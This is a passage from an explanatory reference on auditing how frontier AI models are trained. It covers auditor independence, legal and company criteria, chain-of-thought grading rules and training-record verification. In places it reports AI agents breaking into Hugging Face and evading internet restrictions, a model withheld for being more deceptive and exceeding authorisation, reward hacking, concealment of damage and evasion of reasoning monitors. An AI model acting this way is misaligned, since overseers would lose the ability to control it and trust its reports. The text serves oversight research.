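Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes to organise this work around developers' safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. One of the questions in the OpenAI pilot is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. This is worth asking because Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses.

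A checkable criterion would also need a pass condition. Suppose a model sometimes breaks a file during a training task, then either reports the damage or hides it. The criterion could require that hiding the damage never earn more reward, on average, than reporting it. To check this, evaluators could randomly choose 200 tasks from those where the log contains attempts of both kinds. If the average reward was 0.8 for hiding the damage and 0.5 for reporting it, training favoured concealment on those tasks, whatever the developer intended. The model might also have completed more of the task when it hid the damage, so the evaluators would have to compare attempts that were otherwise equally good.

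That would be an artefact check on the log of scored attempts. To find out whether those rewards made the model more deceptive, an auditor would need an effect check, perhaps comparing two short training runs from the same checkpoint, one with the original rewards and one with corrected ones.

### Who controls what the public learns

Information about rewards is also valuable to competitors, so a developer might let evaluators see it but object to their publishing it. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication. One measure under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work.

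Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

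The companies' concern about leaks is reasonable. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. Homewood and colleagues recommend vetting reviewers, dividing duties among them and recording which files they open. They add that reviewers may find weaknesses the company can fix, so a review could improve security overall.

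Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, auditors could work in secure environments, and the full report would go to the board, relevant executives and sometimes regulators. The public would receive a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

These measures protect secrets reasonably well, but readers may have to accept a conclusion about training without seeing the evidence. OpenAI can limit how much evidence Apollo publishes, though Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo should use that right to say which claims it could not test. Otherwise, readers might assume it checked everything and found no problems.

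### Money and independence

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. At $1 million, an AAL-2 audit would add less than 1% to the cost of developing a leading system, not counting the time of the engineers and lawyers who assist the auditors. Small companies would find the cost harder to bear. Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimalist review for companies that want to save money, but the reviewer would see almost nothing of training.

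Who pays for an audit may be a bigger problem than how much it costs, because auditors may be lenient with the companies that hire them. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues therefore want limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, and a strict separation between auditing and consulting. At AAL-3, somebody other than the audited company would have to pay. They suggest insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry, but do not recommend one because there is little evidence about which would work best.

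Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty would not satisfy these conditions. Anthropic pays for the work directly and, according to Tom's Guide, already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. This would remove the direct payment, but the non-profits would still depend on Anthropic for access and would need to find funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in the CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva that the evaluators need a viable business model.

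### Few auditors and no common rules

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. They think this is probably enough for broad coverage at the lower levels if auditors recruit from universities, accounting firms and security companies. They propose accreditation with specialist qualifications, and would let unaccredited people do limited technical work. The shortage will be harder to solve for reinforcement learning, because many of the people best able to find a flaw in a grader work for the companies that auditors would examine. Brundage and colleagues would allow recent employees to join an audit as specialists if somebody else leads it and everyone discloses their financial interests.

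Without common rules, a developer can also look for an auditor who asks easier questions. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise financial auditors. The body would set standards for audits, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It might, for example, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to check whether the results agree.

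Such a body could make audits more consistent, but financial auditors also have detailed accounting rules to check a company's books against. Brundage and colleagues do not propose equivalent rules for AI. They mention a suggestion that governments set a limit on risk for developers and let private organisations find efficient ways to meet it. To apply that to reinforcement learning, someone would still have to decide how many wrongly rewarded attempts are too many.

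## Which written rules give auditors concrete criteria for training?

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors take their standards from laws, industry practice and companies' own policies. Auditors could also use checklists by researchers and public audit offices, and OpenAI's September 2026 list of practices for reinforcement learning. Most of these rules require a developer to describe its training or to have a process for it. Few restrict how it trains a model, and even fewer do so precisely enough for two auditors to reach the same finding.

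*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an auditable system as one that somebody can independently evaluate against predefined standards. Without those standards, better records would not make a system auditable.

### Checklists from researchers and public auditors

Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022), in *capAI*, set out to turn ethical principles into "verifiable criteria". They wrote for companies that would have to assess their own systems under the European Union's AI Act, which was then a draft. Their review protocol has 40 items and follows a system from design to retirement. For each item, a named person in the company, such as the project manager or a data scientist, confirms a statement and usually supplies evidence. Eleven items cover data and training, including these five:

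| Item | Wording | Evidence | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | "The data used to develop the AI application has been documented" | A list of the data | Record |
| 12 | "The risks identified in the data impact assessment have been considered and addressed" | How the team handled missing or unbalanced data, for example | Procedure |
| 17 | "The strategy for validating the model has been defined" | A brief description | Record |
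| 19 | "The setting of hyperparameters has been documented" | Reasons for the chosen settings | Record |
| 20 | "The model fulfils the established performance criteria levels" | Documentation of performance | Artefact |

Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose for a training run, such as how far each step may change the model. Of the eleven items, five call for record checks, five for procedure checks, one (item 20) for an artefact check, and none for an effect check.

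The procedure checks are loose enough that auditors could reach different conclusions. Suppose a team finds that only 3% of its training pictures show people over 70, and adds a few dozen more pictures of people that age. One auditor might accept that the team has "addressed" the risk, while another might want the share to match that age group's share of the population.

Item 8 makes item 20 more useful by having the company define performance criteria at the design stage. Floridi and colleagues recommend doing this before any software development, since managers and data scientists under pressure may otherwise find reasons afterwards to call the results good, a risk SMACTR did not protect against. If a company writes down in March that its model must classify 95% of a specified test set correctly, an auditor can check in October whether it does. The company still chooses the number, and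 could choose one that is easy to meet.

The protocol has no item on rewards, although it was written with the knowledge that the draft Act covered reinforcement learning. Its items suit models that learn from a fixed table of past cases. A company could complete all 40 without telling anyone how it scored a chatbot's answers.

Drawing on experience with government software, the public audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a white paper with a catalogue of suggested audits and a tool for producing questionnaires. The paper also draws on pilot audits of machine learning, according to *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the German office, the Bundesrechnungshof.

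Beckstrom, the Norwegian office's chief data scientist, warns in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a summary of the white paper, that developers who test a model on its training data will probably overstate its performance. An auditor could therefore require that no record in the test set also appear in the training set. This is an artefact check that a program can do by comparing the two files. The rule would need to define a shared record, because the same person may have applied for a benefit twice with slightly different details.

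Beckstrom also suggests training and testing other models to verify that the agency chose a suitable one. This comes close to an effect check, since the auditor can see what difference the choice made. The same method could help with data minimisation, the principle in EU privacy law that an organisation should use only the personal data it needs. An auditor who doubts that a fraud model needs people's place of birth could retrain it without that column. If the retrained model catches as many frauds as before, the agency will struggle to justify using the column. A small model like this takes little compute to retrain, unlike a frontier language model.

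The auditors have since produced a second catalogue with Brazil's audit office. According to the UK's National Audit Office, the catalogue turns risks into checklist-based expectations for each stage, including data quality, model development and change control.

Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, divide development into data management, model selection, development and operation, and say that auditors can examine each phase independently. They use the same seven levels of access as Koshiyama and colleagues, but consider in more detail what an auditor could do with them. An auditor who can change a model's parameters can retrain it to test a hypothesis. At the next level, which an effect check requires, the auditor also knows the objective the developer used in training and can refit the model with it. Akula and Garibay look to regulators, sector bodies and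 companies for the criteria. They think an audit at the lowest level of access, where the auditor has only a checklist, may best suit low-risk applications.

A checklist from the European Data Protection Board's expert programme, EDPB (2024), treats training as a separate stage of data processing. This helps because a company might have a lawful reason to use somebody's medical record for treatment but not to train a model on it. But stages that are separate in privacy law may overlap in practice, as when a developer trains a chatbot on last month's conversations with users.

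### What EU law requires of training

The final AI Act of 2024 restricts training data only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The provider must also examine the data for certain biases, take appropriate measures against them and identify gaps in the data.

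An auditor could apply Article 10 with an artefact check, since it concerns a property of the data. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a pass. The European Commission's 2021 draft required the data, without qualification, to be representative, free of errors and complete. That wording was clear, but almost no large dataset could have met it. The later qualifications make the duty possible to meet, but leave auditors to decide what is sufficient. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, had instead asked lawmakers to translate the draft's vague concepts into verifiable criteria.

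Harmonised European standards could supply the missing detail, and a provider that follows them can be presumed to comply. A standard for recruitment tools, for example, could set a minimum number of training records for each age group. Without such figures, a provider has considerable freedom, because in most cases it will assess itself. Under Annex VI, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation and checks its own design and development process.

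The duties for general-purpose models are different and mostly require description. Article 53 requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model and give the documentation to the authorities on request. Annex XI lists the details, including where the data came from, how the developer filtered it, how much computing power the training took, and "what the model is designed to optimise for".

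That last phrase is the closest the Act comes to a rule about rewards. An auditor could use it to object if a developer documented its training data thoroughly and left out its reward models. But a developer that rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking fulfills the duty to document if it records this accurately. Other provisions of the law might restrict such a product, but Annex XI contains no criteria for which objectives are acceptable.

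Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, using a template the Commission issued in July 2025. The summary covers both pre-training and post-training data. For text collected from the web, most developers list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content they took. An auditor with the collection logs could recompute this list to check it. An accurate list meets the requirement regardless of the quality of the sites on it.

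According to the newsletter article *Auditing AI*, such disclosures can encourage good practice and help people hold a developer to account later, and they remain useful when opinions change about what is acceptable. The article also concludes that nobody can definitively establish from training data alone whether a system has certain characteristics.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with these duties. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form for the documentation. Its copyright chapter also restricts how developers collect data. Signatories promise that their crawlers, the programs that gather web pages, will obey robots.txt, a file in which a website can tell crawlers to stay away. An auditor can carry out a precise procedure check by comparing the log of each visit with the file as it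 stood that day. This is probably the most checkable training criterion in the Code, but its purpose is to protect the owners of web content, and a model trained only on pages from websites that allow crawling could still be dangerous.

The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. It gives filtering training data as an example of a measure against risk, and mentions data that might teach a model to write misleading reasoning. The developer decides which measures are appropriate and justifies the remaining risk. The chapter therefore resembles the company frameworks that Homewood and colleagues want reviewers to check, but it has more rules about what the framework must contain.

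In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI. The framework applies its processes for assessing and reducing risk to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases internally. An auditor who wanted to use the framework to judge a training run would first have to establish whether it covers a model that OpenAI has not yet deployed.

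### Management standards and audit duties

OpenAI also describes its approach as informed by ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Independent certifiers can audit a company against this standard, and some of its controls concern training data. For example, the company must define data quality requirements and ensure that the data meets them, record where the data came from, and document how it chose its methods for preparing the data.

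The control on data quality constrains training, but the company decides how much. A developer with lax requirements can pass where a stricter one fails, as in reviews against a company's own safety framework. Being informed by the standard is also weaker than holding a certificate, because a company can adopt only the parts it likes.

A duty to undergo an audit, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315, can ensure that someone examines a developer who would rather not be audited, but the auditor would still need to get criteria for training from another source.

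### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI came closer to supplying such rules on 29 September 2026, when it published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. OpenAI applied it before deployment, to the reinforcement learning run, because a model can cause harm during training, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into Hugging Face.

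OpenAI grouped its practices under alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of them, and the first column below lists some of those. The other columns apply the four kinds of check used throughout this reference.

| Practice | Kind of check | What an auditor would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training datasets using AI agents, manual review and quality checks | Procedure | How many faulty tasks may remain |
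| Adjust graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments | Artefact | What counts as an exploit |
| Track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds for blocking | Artefact | The thresholds, and how to measure recognition |
| Keep the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders | Procedure | Which graders and which runs |
| Store transcripts of agents' work so that nobody can alter them | Procedure | Which transcripts, and for how long |
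| Monitor agents live, and pause a run automatically before it causes harm | Procedure | What share of harmful actions the monitor must catch |

These rules are much more specific than a promise to train responsibly, and an auditor could check several of them if they included a number and a definition. But the number can be hard to obtain. Claiming that a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions requires knowing how many there were, including those it missed. In practice, the developer would have to stage some harmful actions and count how many the monitor caught, and an agent might invent others that nobody thought to stage.

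OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It invited comments on the guidelines, which it said covered only reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the measures would be enough, but thought that full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead of where we are today". Full implementation matters for auditing because an auditor cannot hold a company to measures it only aspires to take.

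By November, OpenAI had made some of its language firmer. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it says it has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. An auditor can check whether each review took place before the model moved on. But OpenAI also says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so an auditor could not treat the lack of a review by that group as a violation.

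OpenAI also considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. This rule makes clear what to check and what counts as passing, but an auditor should test the barrier as well as read its settings. In September, one of the company's agents found a gap in its internet restrictions during a training task and queried a public chatbot. An auditor who had only confirmed that the restrictions were on might have missed the gap. OpenAI says it now has teams of its strongest models try to escape, which would give auditors better evidence. Even a perfect barrier would only limit what the model can reach during training, and would not show what goals the model was learning.

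### Keeping the model's reasoning from graders

Hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders affects what training rewards. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to find out whether the model is cheating. If a grader also read the reasoning and marked the model down for admitting that it planned to cheat, the model could score higher by cheating without admitting it, and the developer would lose a useful warning.

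A checkable version of the rule might read: "In every reinforcement learning run that contributed to the released model, no text from the model's reasoning reached any automated grader whose score affected the reward."

The rule's object needs this much detail because developers may build a model in many training runs. An auditor who examined only the last run could miss that the developer had graded the model's reasoning in an earlier one, with effects that carried forward. A developer might also train a new model on answers written by an older one. The auditor would then have to decide whether the older model's runs "contributed" to the new model, so the rule should settle this in advance. It should probably include those runs if the new model learnt from the older one's reasoning.

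Training passes only if no attempts were exposed. To check this, the auditor needs the graders' code, the code that assembles each grader's input, and a log of those inputs. The agents' transcripts are not enough, even if nobody can alter them, because they record only what the model wrote, not what the program passed to the grader. With both the transcripts and the input log, the auditor can have a computer search every grader's input for passages copied from the reasoning.

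The auditor should search all the attempts, not just a sample. If a run had 10 million attempts and a random sample of 3,000 contained no exposed reasoning, the auditor could be 95% confident that the rate of exposure was below 0.1%, but a rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly 10,000 exposures.

A search for copied text would miss a summary of the reasoning, but the auditor could look for one with a test similar to planting canaries. On attempts set aside from training, the auditor adds an odd but harmless statement to the reasoning, such as that the task reminds the model of a green bicycle, then checks whether anything a grader receives mentions bicycles.

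Several exceptions need wording of their own:

- Monitors have to read the reasoning to do their job. The rule should allow this if their verdicts never affect the reward. If engineers delete every attempt that a monitor flags, the model learns only from the others, and may come to avoid the words that set off the monitor.
- A program that penalises long reasoning only needs to count the words. It does not receive any text, so it would pass under the wording above, though it could teach the model to leave steps out.
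- A model may repeat some of its reasoning in its answer, which the grader has to see. The search would find a match even though the developer did nothing wrong.
- People may rate answers too. The practice covers automated graders, but a person who sees the reasoning and rewards a reassuring version could have the same effect.

The rule also makes another of OpenAI's practices harder to follow. The company wants graders to penalise models that exploit their environments, and the clearest evidence of an exploit may be in the reasoning. A grader that can't see the reasoning has to recognise exploits from the model's actions alone, so it will probably miss some and reward the model for them. OpenAI seems to accept this risk to keep the reasoning informative. That is a reasonable choice, but a developer that cared more about eliminating exploits might choose differently.

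OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally been shown the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning behind its recent models, and investigated the consequences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer considered the evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions) and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The affected runs would fail the criterion above even if they did no damage.

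A pass would leave just as much unknown, because it would establish only that one particular pressure on the reasoning was absent. Even if the grader never sees the reasoning, its scores for the final answers still change the parameters that produce both. A model rewarded for sounding confident in its answers might express less doubt in its reasoning. It might also have learnt to write misleading reasoning from fine-tuning examples.

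An effect check would measure how much that pressure matters. The developer could start two short training runs from the same checkpoint, with the same tasks and number of attempts, and let the graders see the reasoning in only one. An auditor would then plant opportunities to cheat and count how often a monitor catches each model. If the monitor caught 90% of the cheating by the model whose reasoning was hidden from the graders, but only 60% of the other model's, that would be good evidence that the rule protects monitorability, at least in short runs. OpenAI already evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, so it has some of the tools for this comparison.

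### Why numerical limits are rare

The specimen rule has an unusually simple limit of zero. Other numbers in rules about training are mostly thresholds for which developers have duties. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. This threshold measures only the amount of computation, so it can't show whether the training was done well.

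OpenAI has proposed another number of this kind. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on capability limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before a model exceeds one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values for better predictions:

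perplexity = 2^(total surprise in bits ÷ number of tokens)

A model divides text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The surprise of a token is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it. If a model gives every token in a passage a probability of one in eight, the surprise is 3 bits per token and the perplexity is 8.

InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits these values are hard to compare between laboratories. One possible reason is that laboratories divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 3,000 bits. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 750 longer ones, their perplexities are 8 and 16. A rule for models with a perplexity below 10 would cover only the first. Regulators could avoid this by counting bits per character instead,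 but they would have to keep the passage secret, since a model trained on it would predict it too well.

Secrecy also makes verification harder. OpenAI published a history of its models' perplexity, but InfoCom reports that the values come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. A limit on faulty rewards would raise the same problem. Even if the limit were public, readers could compare two developers only if both used similar tasks and definitions of a fault. To show that they did, the developers would have to reveal tasks and graders that they spent a lot of money designing.

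In other cases, people disagree about what the number should measure. Akula and Garibay point out that no algorithm can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two towns, and 50 from the first and 20 from the second would repay a loan. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, treating everyone who would repay equally, but it would approve applicants from the first town two and a half times as often as those from the second. If the lender approved 35 from each town instead, it would reject 15 people who would have repaid and lend to 15 who would not. A limit on the gap in approval rates and a limit on wrongly rejected applicants would therefore push training in opposite directions. An auditor can check either limit but has no technical way to choose between them.

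Developers can also treat a limit as a target, just as they can with a benchmark score. The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* warns that developers often focus on optimising particular numbers and may neglect compliance, transparency and fairness.

Training methods also change quickly. Floridi and colleagues wrote their checklist in 2022 for models that learn from fixed data, and much of it was already a poor fit for chatbots trained with rewards. Perplexity has a similar weakness. Pachocki acknowledges that it does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI expects its own training practices to change too. Rules that name a technique will therefore need frequent revision, which legislators are bad at. A standards body might do it better. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to establish one by early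 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could revise a limit every few months, but its founders would have an interest in limits they already meet.

The most serious obstacle is that researchers often do not know which training choices cause which traits. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. Such tests can justify withholding a model, which is part of the case for judging outcomes instead of training. But they do not show which reward or dataset made the model worse, so they are little help in writing a rule for the next training run.

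This is also why zero is the easiest limit to set for exposed reasoning. It requires only the belief that exposure might do harm. To justify a limit of one exposed attempt in 10,000, someone would have to know how much exposure makes a model's reasoning misleading. They could perhaps find out by training several copies with different amounts of exposure, but the answer might differ for a larger model or another kind of task.

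## How can an auditor verify what a developer says about training?

To apply even a precise rule about training, an auditor must be able to find out what training took place. Suppose a developer says, "We trained this model on this data, using this procedure." This is true only if the model the auditor is examining came out of that run, the engineers used the code and settings they describe, and they trained on all of the listed data and nothing else. The hardest part to verify is that they used no other data, because a developer can hand over every document it admits to using and not mention the rest.

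### What each kind of access can show

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Casper and his co-authors argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because a developer that knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor with white-box access can also examine and alter the model's parameters, for example by fine-tuning it to see whether a dangerous ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

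White-box access can also support a claim that something is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can try many conversations and report that none showed pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal activity differs between users who say they are liberal and users who say they are conservative. If nobody can tell from that activity which group a user belongs to, that is stronger evidence that the model won't treat the two groups differently.

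But neither kind of access shows how the developer trained the model. In their comparison of techniques, Casper and his co-authors mark evaluations of data and methods as impossible even with white-box access. The parameters do not include a list of training documents or a record of rewards, so an auditor needs outside-the-box access to examine these. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets have found hateful material and child abuse content that others had overlooked.

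Cen and Alur (2024) conclude in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access to the trained model, because data and code alone don't show how a particular system behaves. The same training data can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on the architecture, the settings and the learning algorithm. The same training procedure, or the same "model skeleton" (a system's design without its trained parameters), can also produce many different models.

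The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur present black-box access as a minimum, and say it cannot reveal developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice. They still think auditors often don't need full access to everything used in training, which is reasonable for an audit of hiring software under a law about unequal outcomes. But black-box evidence is of little use for checking a claim about training, because two very different training runs could produce models that give the same answers to all the auditor's questions.

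### Who has to prove it

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The presumption determines who has to produce evidence.

Suppose a rule allows fewer than one harmful document in 1,000, and the auditor reads a random sample and finds none. If the auditor presumes compliance, the developer will pass however small the sample is, so it does best by handing over as little as possible. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the auditor needs enough documents to make that presumption implausible. A hundred would be too few, because a corpus with one harmful document in 1,000 would produce a clean sample of that size about 90% of the time. With a sample of 3,000, that would happen only about 5% of the time.

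New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires bias audits to be "statistically significant" but does not specify which presumption they should test. A statistical test can provide significant evidence against a presumption, but never for it. An auditor who correctly presumes that a tool is fair could therefore collect data indefinitely without meeting the requirement.

Cen and Alur say that whether to presume compliance or non-compliance depends on the context. For claims about training, there is a good case for presuming non-compliance, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

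### Tying the data to the model

A developer can commit to a dataset before training by giving the auditor a hash of every document, along with hashes of the training code and settings. The hashes reveal almost nothing about the contents, but the auditor can use them to detect any file the developer alters later. They do not show that the developer trained on those files.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, describes a way to connect the data with the model. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used to get from each one to the next, along with details such as the settings. A verifier can later load a checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. According to *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), which gives a formal definition, a log is valid if every step meets this condition:

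d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is a saved set of parameters, xᵢ is the data the developer says it used next, and g is the training step. The distance d between the reported result and the result of repeating the step must not exceed the tolerance ε.

Jia and colleagues designed their method to help settle who owns a model and to let customers check training they had outsourced. In both cases, a cheater wants to avoid the cost of training, so the method only has to defeat people who spend less on computing than an honest developer would. But a developer that has used forbidden data has already paid for its training, and may spend much more on a convincing false record. Other researchers later found ways to fool the original method.

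Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to make such a record harder to fake. The developer gives the auditor a training transcript containing the data, code and checkpoints. Before the run, the developer must also combine the hashes of all the documents with a random number and hash the result to get a seed. Public programs then use the seed to generate the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. Changing one character in any document would change the seed and the whole order.

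The developer therefore can't choose convenient starting parameters, such as ones close to those of the finished model. It also can't write or rearrange documents so that each one pushes the parameters in a chosen direction, because it has to commit to the documents before it knows what the parameters will be when the model trains on each one.

### Signs of a false record

Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original, so Choi and colleagues looked for cheaper tests. They found that a model remembers a document best just after training on it, and then gradually forgets. They measure this with the model's loss, or prediction error:

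memorisation = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document

Suppose that at one checkpoint, a model's loss averages 3.20 on held-out documents, which the developer kept out of training, and is 3.05 on one training document. That document's memorisation score is the difference, 0.15. If its score was 0.01 at the previous checkpoint, it rose by 0.14. An auditor would expect this rise if the developer trained on the document between the two checkpoints, as it claimed.

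The auditor can do this for a small sample of documents from every segment, meaning the stretch of training between two checkpoints. Choi and colleagues simulated four ways of cheating:

| What the developer does | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | The parameters jump at the join, and the model has no memory of the data from before it |
| Fills that jump with invented checkpoints | The invented checkpoints show no fresh memory of the data supposedly just used |
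| Trains on extra data without declaring it | The parameters change more than usual, and repeating the segment gives a different result |
| Skips some of the declared data | Too many documents show little or no rise in memorisation |

In the last case, the auditor can estimate how much of the segment the developer might have skipped. The auditor first sets a threshold for the rise in memorisation so that 10% of held-out documents fall below it. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below it too. If 3% of all the segment's documents fall below the threshold, the developer skipped at most about 30% of the segment.

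Choi and colleagues mainly tested GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They found the same memorisation pattern in other models of up to a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones. The pattern appeared weaker near the end of training. Their new tests would add about 1.3% to the computation a training run requires, not counting any segments that the auditor repeats.

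Undeclared data is harder to catch than skipped data because the auditor does not know which documents to test for. In the experiments, the change in the parameters was suspiciously large when the developer added 50% more data of the same kind to a segment, or 5% more of a different kind. But a developer could hide the added data by skipping an equal amount of declared data. The auditor would then have to notice the skipped data or repeat the segment.

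### How much of the run to repeat

Suppose that 1% of the segments in a transcript are false. If the auditor repeats one random segment, there is a 99% chance that it is a true one. The chance of finding at least one false segment among 300 is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This is true of a run of almost any length, so the cost depends on how often the developer saved checkpoints. Repeating 300 segments costs 1% as much as the original training if the run has 30,000 segments, and 30% if it has 1,000 longer ones. For a run that cost $300 million, those shares are $3 million and $90 million.

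Frequent checkpoints take up a lot of storage. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model needs about two terabytes, so 30,000 checkpoints would need 60,000 terabytes. As a compromise, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat a long segment on its own computers and save more closely spaced checkpoints for the auditor to check in the same way. This would also help an auditor who lacks the necessary hardware, which could be very expensive or available only to the developer.

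The auditor should choose the segments at random, and only after the developer has handed over hashes of all its checkpoints. Otherwise the developer could repair the segments it knows the auditor will repeat.

The 95% figure also assumes that the auditor recognises a false segment when repeating it. Because of numerical noise in the hardware, two honest runs never end with exactly the same parameters, so Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the reported and repeated checkpoints by the average distance that each moved from the previous checkpoint. If both moved 10 units and ended up 0.4 apart, the error is 4%. The auditor has to decide how large an error to accept. If that tolerance lets one in five false segments pass, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95% to about 91%.

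A stricter tolerance causes false alarms. If an honest segment has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, an auditor who repeats 300 honest segments has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one failure. A rule for this check should therefore specify what happens after a failure. For example, the auditor might repeat the segment several times before accusing anyone.

A developer trying to avoid detection would probably falsify fewer than 1% of the segments. If it adds undeclared data to only three segments out of 30,000, an auditor who repeats 300 at random has about a 3% chance of choosing any of them. Choi and colleagues propose looking first at segments where the parameters changed unusually, but they concede that a developer could escape both checks by adding a modest amount of data to a small number of segments.

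### Runs that the developer never mentions

A developer could also give the auditor a perfect transcript of one training run and leave out another. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes to catch this with records kept by the chips. Firmware, the software built into a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in the chip's memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of the developer's chips, and the developer would have to produce a transcript of a training run that leads to each snapshot. If no declared run leads to a snapshot, the inspectors have found an undeclared run.

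The sampling arithmetic is the same as before. If a secret run used 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, inspectors who examined 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,000. To detect the run, they would also need that chip to have saved a snapshot during it. Governments would have to track who buys chips to stop the developer from using ones that the inspectors don't know about.

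Shavit says governments could use such monitoring to enforce limits on the amount of computation, bans on certain training data, such as code for exploiting security flaws, or limits on the share of training that uses reinforcement learning. He compares the monitoring to the inspection of nuclear facilities, where the same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or bombs.

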